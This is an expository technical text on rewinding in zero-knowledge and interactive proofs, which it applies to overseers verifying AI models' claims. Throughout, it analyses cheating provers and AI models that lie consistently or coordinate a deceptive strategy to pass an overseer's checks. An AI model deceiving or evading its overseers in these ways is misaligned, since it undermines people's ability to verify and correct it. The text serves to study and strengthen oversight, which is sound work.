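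A verifier learns nothing from a conversation if it could have produced the same conversation by itself. To prove that a protocol has this property, cryptographers describe a simulator, an efficient algorithm that is given the claim and the verifier's program but no witness. The simulator's output must be indistinguishable from a real conversation. The verifier could then work out from a simulated conversation anything it could work out from a real one.

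Take the network protocol from the previous section, in which the verifier asks how a freshly scrambled copy matches one of the two networks. The simulator doesn't know the renaming that connects them, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It guesses which network the verifier will ask about, and scrambles that network to make the copy.
2. It sends the copy to the verifier and reads the question.
3. If the guess was right, it reveals the scrambling, which completes the conversation. If the guess was wrong, it rewinds the verifier to before the copy arrived and starts again with a new guess and a new copy.

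The verifier may study the copy before it chooses a question, but this doesn't help it avoid the simulator's guess. The two networks differ only in the names of their points, so a random scrambling of one looks exactly like a random scrambling of the other. Each try therefore succeeds with probability $1/2$, and the average number of tries is

$$1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 2 \cdot \tfrac14 + 3 \cdot \tfrac18 + \cdots = 2.$$

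Simulating twenty rounds in sequence takes forty tries on average, because the simulator keeps each round it has finished. If the prover instead sent twenty copies at once and received the questions together, the simulator would have to guess all twenty correctly in the same try, which would take about a million tries.

Anyone can prepare for one challenge by picking the reply first. An honest verifier picks its challenge without looking at the first message, so the simulator can choose the challenge itself. A cheating verifier might compute the challenge from the first message, and then the simulator would have to guess. With $N$ possible challenges, a guess is right once in $N$ tries on average. That is eleven tries for the small Schnorr protocol, but at practical sizes $N$ is so large that the method is infeasible.

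### Why one protocol can both hide and reveal

The network protocol is zero knowledge, so the verifier learns nothing from talking to the prover. An extractor can still obtain the renaming by talking to the same prover, because it can rewind the prover, which a verifier in a live exchange can't do. Similarly, the simulator needs no witness because it can rewind the verifier. A real prover without a witness has only one try, and fails half the time.

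*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) defines rewinding access to an algorithm as the ability to start it, send it messages and return it to an earlier point with the same random choices. The extractor has this access to the prover, and the simulator has the same access to the verifier. A verifier always has this access to its own program, so it could run the simulator without the prover. Letting the verifier talk to the prover is safe only if it doesn't have the same access to the prover's program, because it could then run the extractor.

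### Reset attacks on an honest prover

A verifier that can restore the Schnorr prover to the moment after its first message can obtain two replies and compute the secret exponent, just as the extractor did. The prover loses its secret even though it follows the protocol. It can't prevent this by drawing new random numbers after the restore, because a valid reply has to use the $r$ that produced the first message.

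Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues (2001), in *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks*, describe how an attacker could rewind a smartcard. Someone who captures the card may be unable to read its memory, but could disconnect its battery to return it to its initial state, or crash it so that it resumes from an earlier state. Such an attacker, they write, "can simply run the extractor" and later impersonate the card.

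A card that only needs to prove its identity can withstand resets by signing a random document that the other party chooses, using a signature method that needs no randomness or memory. An attacker who resets the card gets either the same signature again or a signature on another document, and it could have requested both without a reset. With a randomised method, the attacker might get two documents signed with the same random choices, which can be as damaging as two Schnorr replies with the same $r$. Bellare and colleagues conclude that identification is much easier than zero knowledge. A signature is not zero knowledge, because it gives the verifier something it couldn't have made alone.

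### Protocols that survive resets

Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues defined the stronger goal, resettable zero knowledge, in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (1999). A protocol meets it if it stays zero knowledge even when the verifier can return the prover to its initial state any number of times and make it reuse the same random choices. Their *Resettable zero-knowledge (extended abstract)* (2000) reported that every zero-knowledge protocol then known was "trivially breakable" under these conditions.

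Their defence has two parts. First, the verifier commits to its challenges before the prover sends anything that depends on the secret. Second, the prover computes its random choices by applying a pseudorandom function to the messages it has received. The function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without it.

For example, suppose the verifier of the small Schnorr protocol commits to the challenge 4. The prover applies its function to the commitment, obtains $r = 3$ and eventually replies with 9. The verifier then resets the prover and tries to get a reply to the challenge 9. If it sends the old commitment, the prover uses $r = 3$ again, but the verifier can open that commitment only to 4, so it gets the same reply as before. If it sends a new commitment to the challenge 9, the function gives a different $r$, say 5, and the reply is 2. As with the restarted prover in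 the previous section, these two replies don't yield the secret.

The commitment also makes simulation easier. The simulator sends a dummy first message, waits for the verifier to open its commitment, and rewinds the verifier to just after it committed. The simulator now knows the challenge and can prepare a matching first message, however many possible challenges there are. But a verifier that can reset the prover can also interleave many conversations. Rewinding the verifier in one conversation may undo progress in others, and if the simulator has to redo those by more rewinding, the work can multiply.

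Canetti and colleagues show how to keep the prover's secret from a verifier that can rewind, for every problem in NP. They rely on a hardness assumption, such as that finding exponents as in Schnorr's protocol is hard. The number of rounds in their protocol is not constant, but a constant number is enough if the verifiers have registered public keys in advance, or if the protocol only has to hide which of several witnesses the prover used. A resettable protocol is also safe when a prover holds many ordinary conversations at once.

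The definition's one restriction, added in an erratum, is that the claims the prover is asked to prove must all be different. Otherwise a verifier could send the same messages to two provers that share their random choices and make the same claim. Different replies would reveal that the provers hold different witnesses, and a simulator without the witnesses cannot reproduce that information.

### Extracting from a protected prover

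Protection against resets rules out the black-box extractors of the previous section. An extractor that works on every successful prover also works on the honest one, so a verifier that can reset the prover could run the extractor and obtain the witness. A protocol can therefore have both a black-box extractor and resettable zero knowledge only if its witnesses are easy to find without any prover.

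*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) avoids this conflict by letting the extractor use the prover's program. An attacker who steals a smartcard can reset it but can't read its program, so the extractor again has a power the attacker lacks.

The verifier now reveals its challenge by stating it and giving a zero-knowledge argument that it is the committed value, instead of opening the commitment. A real verifier can't do this for any other value, but the extractor can because it runs the argument's simulator. The extractor can therefore change the challenge without changing the commitment. The prover keeps using the same $r$, and the extractor gets its two replies.

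In the inner argument the prover does the checking, and an attacker may reset it, so the argument must stay sound under such resets. This property is called resettable soundness. Barak and colleagues show that if the simulator works only by rewinding, such arguments exist only for problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve without a prover. An attacker who can reset the checker could also run the simulator, so the simulator must fail on false claims or the argument would be unsound. Because it succeeds on true claims, running it distinguishes true claims from false ones.

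Their simulator escapes this limit with a technique Boaz Barak introduced the same year. The party making the argument commits to a program, and the checker then sends a long random string. The party proves that either its claim is true or the program it committed to outputs that string, without revealing which. A cheating party can't predict the string, so it can't prove a false claim this way. The simulator has the checker's program and commits to it. That program outputs the string the checker sends, so the simulator can complete the proof using the second alternative.

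Bitansky and Paneth later based a different technique on the impossibility of general program obfuscation. For some programs, anyone who has the code can learn something from it that nobody could learn by running the program, however the code is disguised. An extractor that has the prover's code has the same advantage over a verifier that can only rewind the prover. In 2009, Yi Deng, Vipul Goyal and Amit Sahai constructed protocols that withstand resets of both parties. *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, by Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues, obtains the same result from a much weaker assumption, the existence of functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

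### Provers that keep no private state

All of these defences need the prover to keep something private between messages, such as the key of the pseudorandom function. Even the ordinary Schnorr prover must remember $r$. *Witness-Indistinguishable Arguments of Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (Arnon, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) studies stateless provers, which keep nothing between messages. Each message depends only on the prover's inputs, the conversation so far and fresh randomness. Unlike the prover in a reset attack, a stateless prover makes new random choices when restored.

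Their theorem concerns witness indistinguishability, a weaker guarantee than zero knowledge. It means that the verifier can't tell which of two valid witnesses the prover used. The guarantee is statistical if unlimited computing power wouldn't help to tell them apart. Assume that small circuits can't solve every problem in NP, a slightly stronger form of the usual belief that some of these problems are hard. Then no protocol for the satisfiability of logic formulas can have all four of these properties:

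- the prover is stateless;
- the number of rounds is constant;
- the protocol is statistically witness indistinguishable;
- an efficient black-box extractor obtains a witness from any efficient prover that succeeds often enough.

The result also holds for any number of rounds if the extractor fixes its rewinding plan before it receives any message from the prover. Most natural extractors do this or can be modified to do it.

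Two large sudokus can illustrate the proof. Suppose you have solved only the first. You play the honest prover for the claim that at least one of them has a solution, and run the extractor on yourself. It must output a solution to one of the two. If the extractor can't detect which solution you hold, then about half the time, averaged over which puzzle you had solved, it outputs a solution to the puzzle you hadn't solved. Arnon and colleagues show that a modest list of solved examples would then be enough to solve every solvable puzzle of a given size, because each example makes it possible to solve about half of those that remain.

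Since that would make the problem easy, the extractor must be able to tell the witnesses apart. The rest of the proof turns the extractor into a verifier that can do the same without rewinding. The verifier runs the extractor internally and guesses which of its queries form a single unbroken conversation. It forwards those to the real prover and answers the others itself. It can do so because anyone who has a witness and the conversation so far can compute a stateless prover's next message, and the definition of witness indistinguishability allows the verifier to have both witnesses. If the extractor makes $q$ queries in a protocol with $k$ rounds, and no verifier can distinguish the witnesses with advantage more than $\delta$, then the extractor's advantage is at most

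$$2kq^{k+1}\delta.$$

For constant $k$ this is negligible whenever $\delta$ is, which contradicts the first half of the proof.

A chat model fits this definition of a stateless prover if it samples each reply from the visible conversation and a fixed private file, but not if it keeps hidden reasoning between turns. Hidden state only helps the prover if nobody can reconstruct it from the conversation. This is why the main theorem of Arnon and colleagues concerns one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Without them, anyone could efficiently sample a private state that fits the conversation, so a prover with memory would have no advantage over a stateless one.

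### When the overseer wants disclosure

An overseer that wants to find out what a model knows has no reason to adopt these defences. It should choose a protocol in which it doesn't commit to its challenges in advance, and when it rewinds the model, it should restore the model's random choices too.

A user whose medical records the model holds may instead want them kept secret from anyone who can rewind the model. If other users can return the model to an earlier point in a conversation, they are in the same position as the person with the stolen smartcard, and a resettable protocol could protect the records from them. It can't protect the records from an overseer that can read the whole snapshot, because the snapshot contains both the records and the key of the pseudorandom function. To keep data from that overseer, the user would have to keep it off any machine the overseer controls.

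### Private data and outside judgment

Even without rewinding, some AI outputs are hard to check privately. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer wants to check the conclusion without seeing the records, but the check depends on a physician's judgment of those records. In another example, a company wants to convince a partner that a secret molecule has certain properties. The partner could test a sample, but could also analyse it to find the molecule's structure.

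In both cases, a public procedure $D$ consults an oracle $f$, here the physician or the laboratory. The prover claims that for the published conclusion $x$ there is a private witness $w$ with $D^f(x, w) = 1$. If the procedure used no oracle, standard cryptography would supply a zero-knowledge argument. Chiesa and colleagues prove that there is no general method for constructing such an argument when the procedure uses an oracle, even if the verifier may run for as long as the computation itself. Their result also rules out witness hiding, which allows the verifier to learn something about the witness as long as it can't recover a complete one.

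The proof uses a table in which each row is a molecule and each column is a test. Suppose there are 20 tests and $2^{20}$ molecules, about a million, and every result is an independent coin flip, where 0 means a pass. The prover claims that some molecule passes all 20 tests, and the witness is the name of that molecule. Looking up a result requires submitting the molecule's name.

Now consider a cheating prover that picks a random row and pretends it is all zeros. It runs the honest prover's program, passes on the true results for every other row, and substitutes zeros for this one. The chance that the real table has no all-zero row is

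$$\left(1 - 2^{-20}\right)^{2^{20}} \approx 0.37,$$

and in that case the claim is false and the verifier should reject. If the row really had been all zeros, the prover would have sent exactly the same messages and the verifier should have accepted. The two situations differ only in that row. A verifier that decides correctly in both must therefore look at the row, and to do that it must know the molecule's name. The honest prover's messages must have given it away.

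The theorem puts this as a trade-off between three errors. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the verifier rejects an honest prover, $\beta$ the probability that it accepts a false claim from an efficient cheat, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that someone can efficiently recover a witness from the verifier's side of the conversation. For large tables,

$$\alpha + \beta + \varepsilon > 0.36.$$

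If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are each 1 per cent, the witness leaks at least 34 per cent of the time. Real laboratory results are not independent coin flips, so the theorem doesn't rule out private checks that exploit the structure of a particular test. Chen and colleagues reduce the work of checking by assuming that the computation tolerates some wrong oracle answers. That assumption isn't enough for privacy, since a single query about a molecule can contain its whole structure.

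Adding a second debater can't make checking private in general either, although it can make checking faster than any general single-prover method. If both debaters receive the witness, a dishonest one can give it to the judge. If only the debater making the claim receives it, we can treat the opponent and the judge as one verifier. The debate is then a single-prover argument, so the table argument applies to it.

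Chiesa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by having the oracle sign its answers. The physician or laboratory attaches a digital signature to each question and answer, so anyone can check that the answer is genuine without asking again. Sending the verifier all the signed answers would reveal the records through the questions, so the prover instead gives a zero-knowledge argument that it holds a witness and a set of validly signed answers that make the procedure accept. Checking that statement requires no oracle, so the standard methods work. The verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, and the verifier consults the oracle only to obtain the key for checking signatures.

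Where debate assumes an honest opponent, the construction assumes a trustworthy signer, who sees the private questions and must sign only genuine answers. It also assumes that nobody can find two inputs that give the same hash function output, so an AI system that could do this might prove false claims. The secrecy is statistical, so breaking the hash function later would not expose the data from an old conversation.

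The security proof rewinds both the verifier and the prover. A simulator guesses the verifier's challenge and rewinds the verifier, which shows that the records stay hidden. An extractor rewinds the prover to recover the signed answers, which shows that a false claim would require a forged signature. The records are therefore hidden from an employer in an ordinary exchange, but an employer that could restore the AI system to an earlier point could run the extractor and read them.

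## How rewinding forces a prover to give consistent answers

An extractor rewinds a prover until it has the whole secret. A verifier can also rewind a prover just to keep its answers consistent. The verifier asks a few questions, each from the same snapshot, so the prover has to respond as if it had written down its answer to every possible question beforehand, even though the verifier never learns most of those answers.

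### Four points and three colours

Four points, A, B, C and D, are connected by six edges, one for each pair. A prover claims that it has coloured each point red, green or blue so that no edge connects two points of the same colour. The claim is false, because with only three colours two of the four points must share one, and an edge connects every pair.

Suppose the verifier picks the edge between A and B and asks for the colours of both ends in one conversation. The prover says that A is red and then that B is green. If the verifier later asks about the edge between C and D, the prover again says red and green. It can name two different colours for any edge, so it passes every time.

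Now the verifier saves a snapshot before its first question. It picks one of the six edges at random, asks for the colour of one end, restores the snapshot and asks for the colour of the other end. Let $f(v)$ be the prover's reply when $v$ is the only point it has heard about since the snapshot. The four values $f(A)$, $f(B)$, $f(C)$ and $f(D)$ form a colouring, even if the prover never worked one out and makes up each reply on the spot. This colouring must fail on at least one edge, so a random edge exposes the prover with probability at least $1/6$. The chance that it survives 25 trials is at most

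$$\left(\tfrac56\right)^{25} \approx 0.01.$$

The prover gains nothing by changing its colouring between trials, even if the verifier lets it remember earlier ones, because it enters each trial with some colouring and the verifier picks the new edge at random. Restoring the prover's state matters within a trial, where it stops the reply about one end of the edge from depending on the question about the other.

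The verifier must also word both questions the same way. If it asks for "the first end, A" and then for "the second end, B", the prover can answer red to every question about a first end and blue to every question about a second end. These replies also come from a fixed function, but it has eight values instead of four, and it passes every check.

Random checks save work only if a false claim must fail in many places. On a graph with a million edges, the best false colouring may fail on a single edge, and the verifier then needs about 4.6 million random checks for a 99 per cent chance of finding it.

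### Suspects in separate rooms

Cryptographers first obtained this consistency by adding another prover. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) compared the provers to two suspects who prepare a joint alibi before police question them in separate rooms. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts, they can't exchange messages or see each other's questions from the verifier.

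Ben-Or and colleagues wanted to do without unproven assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Physical separation replaces these assumptions in their model, and every problem in NP then has a zero-knowledge proof. The main tool is a commitment that uses no cryptography. Before the questioning, the two provers share a random number $r$, which is 0, 1 or 2. To commit to a bit $m$, the main prover receives a random bit $c$ from the verifier and replies, modulo 3, with

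$$r + m \;\text{ if } c = 0, \qquad -r + m \;\text{ if } c = 1.$$

To open the commitment, the verifier asks the other prover for $r$. Until then the reply reveals nothing about $m$, because $r$ masks it.

Suppose $r = 2$ and $m = 1$, and the provers later want to pretend the bit was 0. If $c$ was 0, the main prover replied 0, so the other prover has to claim that $r$ was 0. If $c$ was 1, the reply was $-1$, which is 2 modulo 3, so the other prover has to claim that $r$ was 1. The other prover doesn't know $c$, so the verifier catches the lie half the time. Repeating the commitment makes the chance that the lie goes undetected as small as the verifier likes.

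A restored copy can take the place of the other prover here. The verifier restores the main prover to before it received $c$ and asks for $r$, and the copy is no better able to lie. But the commitment no longer hides anything, because a verifier that can rewind can also send both values of $c$ and add the replies:

$$(r + m) + (-r + m) = 2m.$$

In the example, the replies are 0 and 2. Their sum is 2, so $m = 1$, and the verifier has learned the bit before anyone opened the commitment. Replacing separate provers with copies therefore preserves soundness but can destroy zero knowledge. Ben-Or and colleagues similarly note that provers that keep no memory, and instead receive the whole history with each question, can convince a verifier of exactly the same claims. For zero knowledge, however, such a prover has to check that the history really took place before it answers.

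### From provers to a written proof

The same remark credits the idea of replacing the provers with an oracle to Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. Their oracle is a prover that must fix its answer to every possible question before the protocol begins. They prove that a verifier with this oracle can check exactly the same problems as a verifier with several separate provers.

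In one direction of the proof, the verifier only has to label each oracle query with a prover number $i$ and a list of messages, to ask what prover $i$ would say after those messages. A cheating oracle can do no better than cheating provers, because separate provers could agree beforehand to answer from the same table.

The other direction is harder because a prover, unlike an oracle, remembers the questions it has heard. Fortnow and colleagues have the verifier put each question to many provers, chosen at random from a larger group, and reject unless they all agree. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, describes a simpler check that needs only two provers. The verifier asks one prover all its questions, then repeats a randomly chosen question to the other and rejects if the answers differ.

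Babai and colleagues proved in that paper that two provers can handle NEXP. One ordinary prover is limited to PSPACE, and they attribute the whole increase to the "seemingly slight difference" between a prover that can adapt its answers and an oracle that can't.

Consistency matters in the last step of the proof, when the verifier needs the value of a polynomial at a random point. In the single-prover protocol for PSPACE, the verifier knows the polynomial and computes the value itself. For a problem in NEXP, the polynomial depends on an exponentially long witness, so the verifier has to ask for the value. A prover that remembers the conversation knows which value the verifier will accept and can supply it. A fixed oracle can't adapt its answer in this way, because it receives only the point, and the same point could come up in many conversations that call for different values. The verifier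 must separately test, by sampling, that the oracle's answers are close to a polynomial of low degree. Rewinding makes one prover behave like a fixed oracle, so a verifier that can rewind needs only one prover for NEXP.

A fixed oracle is also like a very long written proof that the verifier may open at any page. If the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen symbols, the proof is called a probabilistically checkable proof. The table of colours is a simple example in which the verifier reads two symbols. On a large graph it has the weakness described above, because a false table may be wrong about only one edge in a million.

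Researchers removed this weakness in the early 1990s. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2007) summarise the result in *On Dinur's proof of the PCP theorem*, explaining that proofs can be transformed into probabilistically checkable ones with only a modest increase in length. For colourings, one version turns the graph into a somewhat larger one with more colours, where each edge has a rule for which pairs of colours it allows. A valid colouring of the old graph gives a colouring of the new one that satisfies every edge. If the old graph has no valid colouring, every colouring of the new graph fails on at least a fixed fraction of the edges, however large the graph is. If that fraction is 1 per cent, checking about 460 random edges exposes a false claim with 99 per cent probability.

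An interactive oracle proof spreads the written proof over several rounds. The prover writes a long string, the verifier sends a random message, the prover writes another string that may depend on that message, and so on. At the end, the verifier reads a few symbols from each string. According to Guan and colleagues, most practical proof systems start from this design because it is efficient for both sides. But the design requires each string to stay fixed once written, and the strings are too long to send to the verifier. A practical system must therefore stop the prover from changing them. Commitments based on hash functions do this against provers with limited computing power. Adding a second prover also does this, but weakens soundness.

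### The definition and the conversion

Guan and colleagues use rewinding instead. In their definition, a rewindable interactive proof for a relation $R$ pairs a deterministic prover with an efficient randomised verifier that can query the prover's next-message function, choosing each query in light of earlier replies. Completeness and soundness then take this form:

- **Completeness.** If $(x, w)$ is in $R$ and the honest prover has $w$, the verifier accepts with probability 1.
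- **Soundness.** If $x$ has no witness, then for every function $\tilde P$ from sequences of messages to replies, $\Pr[V^{\tilde P}(x) = 1] \leq \varepsilon$, where the probability is over the verifier's random choices.

The notation $V^{\tilde P}(x) = 1$ means that the verifier accepts $x$ after querying $\tilde P$. Because $\tilde P$ can be any function, the soundness condition doesn't limit a cheating prover's computing power or require its replies on different branches to be consistent with each other.

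For soundness, this is the oracle of Fortnow and colleagues with message histories as the questions. The advance is that whoever runs the prover's machine can get such an oracle from one untrusted prover, without a second prover to check it against. The honest prover also doesn't have to write out a table of replies, since it can compute each reply when the verifier asks.

To convert an interactive oracle proof into a rewindable one, let $\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots$ be the verifier's random messages, so that the prover writes its $j$th string after receiving $\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_{j-1}$. The new protocol works as follows:

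1. The prover computes each string as before, but keeps it and sends an empty message.
2. When the original verifier would read position $q$ of string $j$, the new verifier restores the prover to the moment when it settled string $j$ and asks for position $q$.
3. The new verifier accepts if the original verifier would accept the same symbols.

An honest prover reads each symbol from the string it has kept, so the verifier always accepts a true claim. For soundness, consider any cheating prover $\tilde P$ and define

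$$s_j(q) = \tilde P(\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_{j-1}, q).$$

For each $j$, the replies $s_j(q)$ at all positions $q$ make up a complete string. This string depends only on messages the prover had received before string $j$ was due, so a cheating prover in the original protocol could have written the same string. Every symbol the new verifier obtains comes from one of these strings, so the new verifier accepts exactly as often as the original verifier would accept that cheating prover. The new protocol's soundness error is therefore no larger than the original's.

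The argument works only if the verifier restores the right snapshot. Suppose the prover claims that two lists of eleven numbers, $A$ and $B$, are both straight lines, meaning that entry $i$ of each has the form $u + vi$ modulo 11. The verifier sends a random number $\rho$, and the prover replies with a line $C$ that it claims equals $A + \rho B$. If either list is not a line, $A + \rho B$ is a line for at most one of the eleven values of $\rho$. For every other value, $C$ must be wrong in at least one position. The verifier checks a random position for an error.

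Suppose that $\rho = 3$ and $C(i) = 2 + 5i$, and that the verifier picks position 4, where $C$ is 22, or 0 modulo 11. If the verifier asks for $A(4)$ and $B(4)$ at this point, the prover can answer 4 and 6, which pass because $4 + 3 \times 6 = 22$. The prover could have chosen any value for $B(4)$ and computed an $A(4)$ to match. To prevent this, the verifier rewinds the prover to its state before it received $\rho$, and does so again between the two questions. Each answer then depends only on the list and the position.

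To reduce the error further, the verifier repeats the whole protocol with new random choices and restores the prover to its initial state before each run. The runs are then independent, so their error probabilities multiply. If a false claim passes each run with probability $1/3$, it passes all of 26 runs with probability less than one in a trillion.

### The cost of using a second prover instead

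Guan and colleagues also show that rewindable proofs and multi-prover proofs can handle the same problems. The verifier can turn a multi-prover proof into a rewindable one by labeling each message with the number of its intended prover and keeping a separate history for each number. The replies in each history then come, in effect, from a separate prover, so the soundness error doesn't change.

The reverse conversion is less efficient. The verifier runs the rewindable proof with a main prover that can't be rewound and that receives all $q$ queries. It then sends a random one of those queries to a second prover and rejects if the two replies differ. The second prover receives only that query, so its reply is a fixed function of the query.

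Let $e$ be the soundness error of the rewindable proof, and let $b$ be the probability that the main prover departs from this function on at least one query. If it never departs, the verifier is dealing with a fixed function and accepts a false claim with probability at most $e$. If it departs even once, the random check finds the difference with probability at least $1/q$. Together these give

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \;\leq\; \min(e,\, 1-b) + b\left(1 - \frac1q\right).$$

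The right-hand side is largest at $b = 1 - e$, where it equals

$$1 - \frac{1-e}{q}.$$

The bound is exact for the four points. With rewinding, $e = 5/6$ and $q = 2$, so with a second prover the error rises to $11/12$. The provers can reach this error rate by agreeing on a colouring that fails on only one edge. The main prover follows this colouring unless the verifier asks about the bad edge, when it changes the colour of one end. The verifier picks that edge one time in six and then checks the changed end half the time. Reducing the chance of escape to about 1 per cent takes 53 trials with a second prover, compared with 25 with rewinding.

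The loss grows with the number of queries. A rewindable proof with 100 queries and an error of $1/3$ becomes a two-prover proof with an error of about 99.3 per cent. The verifier has to run the two-prover proof 165 times to bring the error back to $1/3$, which takes more than 16,000 questions instead of 100. The bound may overstate the error for a particular protocol, but it shows why an overseer that can rewind a model should do so rather than compare two models' answers.

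### Shared strategies and separate questions

Copies of one model all contain the same information from the snapshot, including any plan to deceive the verifier. The soundness condition already allows for this because it covers every function $\tilde P$, including those whose replies are most carefully coordinated. However, the copies must not have information about each other's questions.

A verifier can reveal this information by asking several questions at once. Fortnow and colleagues describe a game with two provers in which the verifier sends each of them a random bit and each sends a bit back. For each prover, the verifier takes the "or" of the bit it sent and the bit it received, and it accepts if the two results differ. The best strategy wins half the time. If the verifier plays two games at once by sending each prover two bits, the provers can win both games $3/8$ of the time, more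 than the $1/4$ they would get by playing each game independently. Each prover answers 0 in both games if it received two zeros, and otherwise answers 1 in both. They win both games whenever exactly one of them received two zeros, which has probability $2 \times \frac14 \times \frac34 = \frac38$.

The provers do better because each answer in one game can depend on the question in the other. Fortnow and colleagues had assumed in an earlier version of their paper that such games were independent, and later found that their proofs of two results were wrong. A verifier with rewinding avoids the problem by sending each bit to a copy that has seen no other bit. The two games then use four copies, and the chance of winning both is at most a quarter. The copies can run at the same time, as long as each receives only one bit.

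The time at which a question arrives can also reveal information about the other questions. Babai and colleagues point out that their definition excludes this by making each prover a function of the messages alone. A real verifier could fix the schedule of messages in advance, so that a question's arrival time doesn't depend on the other questions.

The verifier must also keep its random choices unpredictable. If a prover knows in advance which edge the verifier will pick, it can settle on a colouring that fails on a different edge. Its restored copies will then give consistent answers without needing to communicate.

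### Consistent lies

Rewinding prevents a prover from adapting its lies to the questions, but not from telling the same lie every time. Suppose the organiser's model puts Dr Lindqvist in the main hall at ten, although she has declined the invitation. Every restored copy gives the same answer, and the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser finds the error only if she checks with Dr Lindqvist. A model that is mistaken about the invitation would give the same answers as one that is lying.

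The colouring example needs no outside check, because every colouring breaks a rule that the verifier can test by itself. For claims about the outside world, a false account may break no such rule. Fortnow and colleagues prove that in such cases even separate provers can be useless. They consider the claim that an oracle answers yes to every question of a given length. If the questions are 100 bits long, there are $2^{100}$ of them, and a single no makes the claim false. The provers can still consistently report that every answer is yes. A verifier that looks up a million answers itself finds a single no with probability less than one in $10^{24}$, and nothing the provers say can reliably direct it to the right question.

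Consistency is more useful when a false claim requires many other false claims. Guan and colleagues therefore adopt Chen and colleagues' restriction to computations that tolerate a small fraction of wrong oracle answers, so that a false output requires many wrong answers. Rewinding holds the prover to one list of claimed answers, and the verifier checks a random sample of them against the oracle.

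## Checking an AI's computation with a rewindable prover

Suppose an AI model reads 500 pages of a company's records and, for each law on a list, reports whether the company has broken it. An expert could check the report by reading every page, but that is a lot of work for one training label. Guan and colleagues use an example like this to ask how an overseer can catch a false report while putting only a few questions to the expert, and without assuming that this model or any other is truthful.

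They describe the computation as a circuit. Most of its gates perform a logical operation on bits. An oracle gate instead sends a question to the expert, who acts as the oracle, and outputs the one-bit answer. One question might be whether page 212 records an illegal payment, and the logic gates would combine the answers into a verdict on each law. Both parties know the circuit $C$. The prover claims that $C$, run on the input $x$ with the oracle's true answers, outputs $a$.

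### Computations that nobody can check cheaply

For some circuits, the verifier has no shortcut. For example, a circuit might make a million yes-or-no queries to an oracle whose answers are independent coin flips, then output whether the number of yes answers is odd. A cheating prover picks one query at random, reverses its answer, and otherwise runs the honest prover's program. Its claim is false because reversing one answer changes whether the total is odd.

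The cheating prover's messages are exactly those an honest prover would send if the oracle had given the reversed answer. The verifier can therefore expose the lie only by putting that particular question to the oracle. The messages don't help it find the question, because the altered table of answers is just as random as the real one. If the verifier always accepts honest provers and makes $q$ queries in a circuit with $\ell$ oracle gates, then

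$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts the false claim}] \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{q}{\ell}.$$

With a thousand queries out of a million, that is 99.9 per cent. Rewinding makes no difference, because every restored copy of the prover uses the same altered table.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves the general impossibility result mentioned in the first section. The result applies even to interactive succinct arguments that only have to stop efficient provers. Any useful protocol must therefore rely on an assumption about the computation or the oracle.

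### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed restricting the problem to robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. To define this exactly, let $w$ be any list of $\ell$ claimed answers, one for each oracle gate. Run the circuit on $x$ with these answers in place of the oracle's, and let $q_j(w)$ be the question that then arrives at gate $j$. The circuit is $\varepsilon$-robust on $x$ if, for every list $w$,

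$$\#\{\,j : w_j \neq O(q_j(w))\,\} \leq \varepsilon \ell \quad\text{implies}\quad C(x, w) = C^O(x).$$

Here $C(x, w)$ is the output with the claimed answers and $C^O(x)$ is the output with the true ones. For example, suppose a circuit takes the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether more than half are yes. If 800 are yes, changing the output requires changing at least 300 answers, so the circuit is 0.299-robust on this input.

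The definition compares each answer with the question the circuit actually produces, which may depend on earlier answers. Suppose the first question is whether English or French law governs a contract, and the answer determines the next 1,000 questions. A prover that lies about the first question and answers the rest truthfully has given one wrong answer out of 1,001, but that answer may have changed the whole result. An investigation that depends this much on one early answer is not robust, even if the rest of it is careful.

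Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, while Guan and colleagues require it only on the input being examined. The weaker condition is useful for majority votes, which are robust when lopsided but not when close.

### Protocols without a rewinding verifier

The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols handles circuits whose questions don't depend on earlier answers. The prover lists every question with its answer. The prover and verifier then run an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of the list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would make the circuit output the claimed result.

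At the end of this exchange, the verifier asks the prover for the roughly $1/\varepsilon$ entries it needs. It sends each query to the oracle, and the prover uses a conventional interactive proof to show that these are the queries the circuit makes on input $x$. At each position, only one entry can pass both checks, so the prover can't adapt its entries to the verifier's choice. If the claim is false, robustness ensures that the true list is far from every valid list, so the verifier will probably reject.

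When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover can't confirm the questions with a conventional proof, because computing them requires the oracle. Chen and colleagues sort the oracle gates into $d$ levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. The verifier works backwards from the last level, using a proof of proximity at each level to reduce claims about that level's questions to claims about earlier questions. The prover also sends a checksum of each level's list at the start. Among the lists close to the right one, at most one matches the checksum, so the prover can't switch from one nearly correct list to another between levels.

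These protocols use no cryptography and are sound against every prover. They make few oracle queries, but the verifier has other work to do. If $D$ is the circuit's depth, meaning its longest chain of gates, and $n$ is the length of the input, the verifier's time in the simpler protocol grows as

$$\varepsilon \ell D + \frac1\varepsilon + n.$$

For a circuit with $2^{26}$ oracle gates (about 67 million), a depth of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the first term is about two billion steps, before constants and logarithmic factors. The verifier can reduce this term by treating the circuit as less robust than it is, but then it needs more oracle queries. The first two terms are equal when each is about 82,000.

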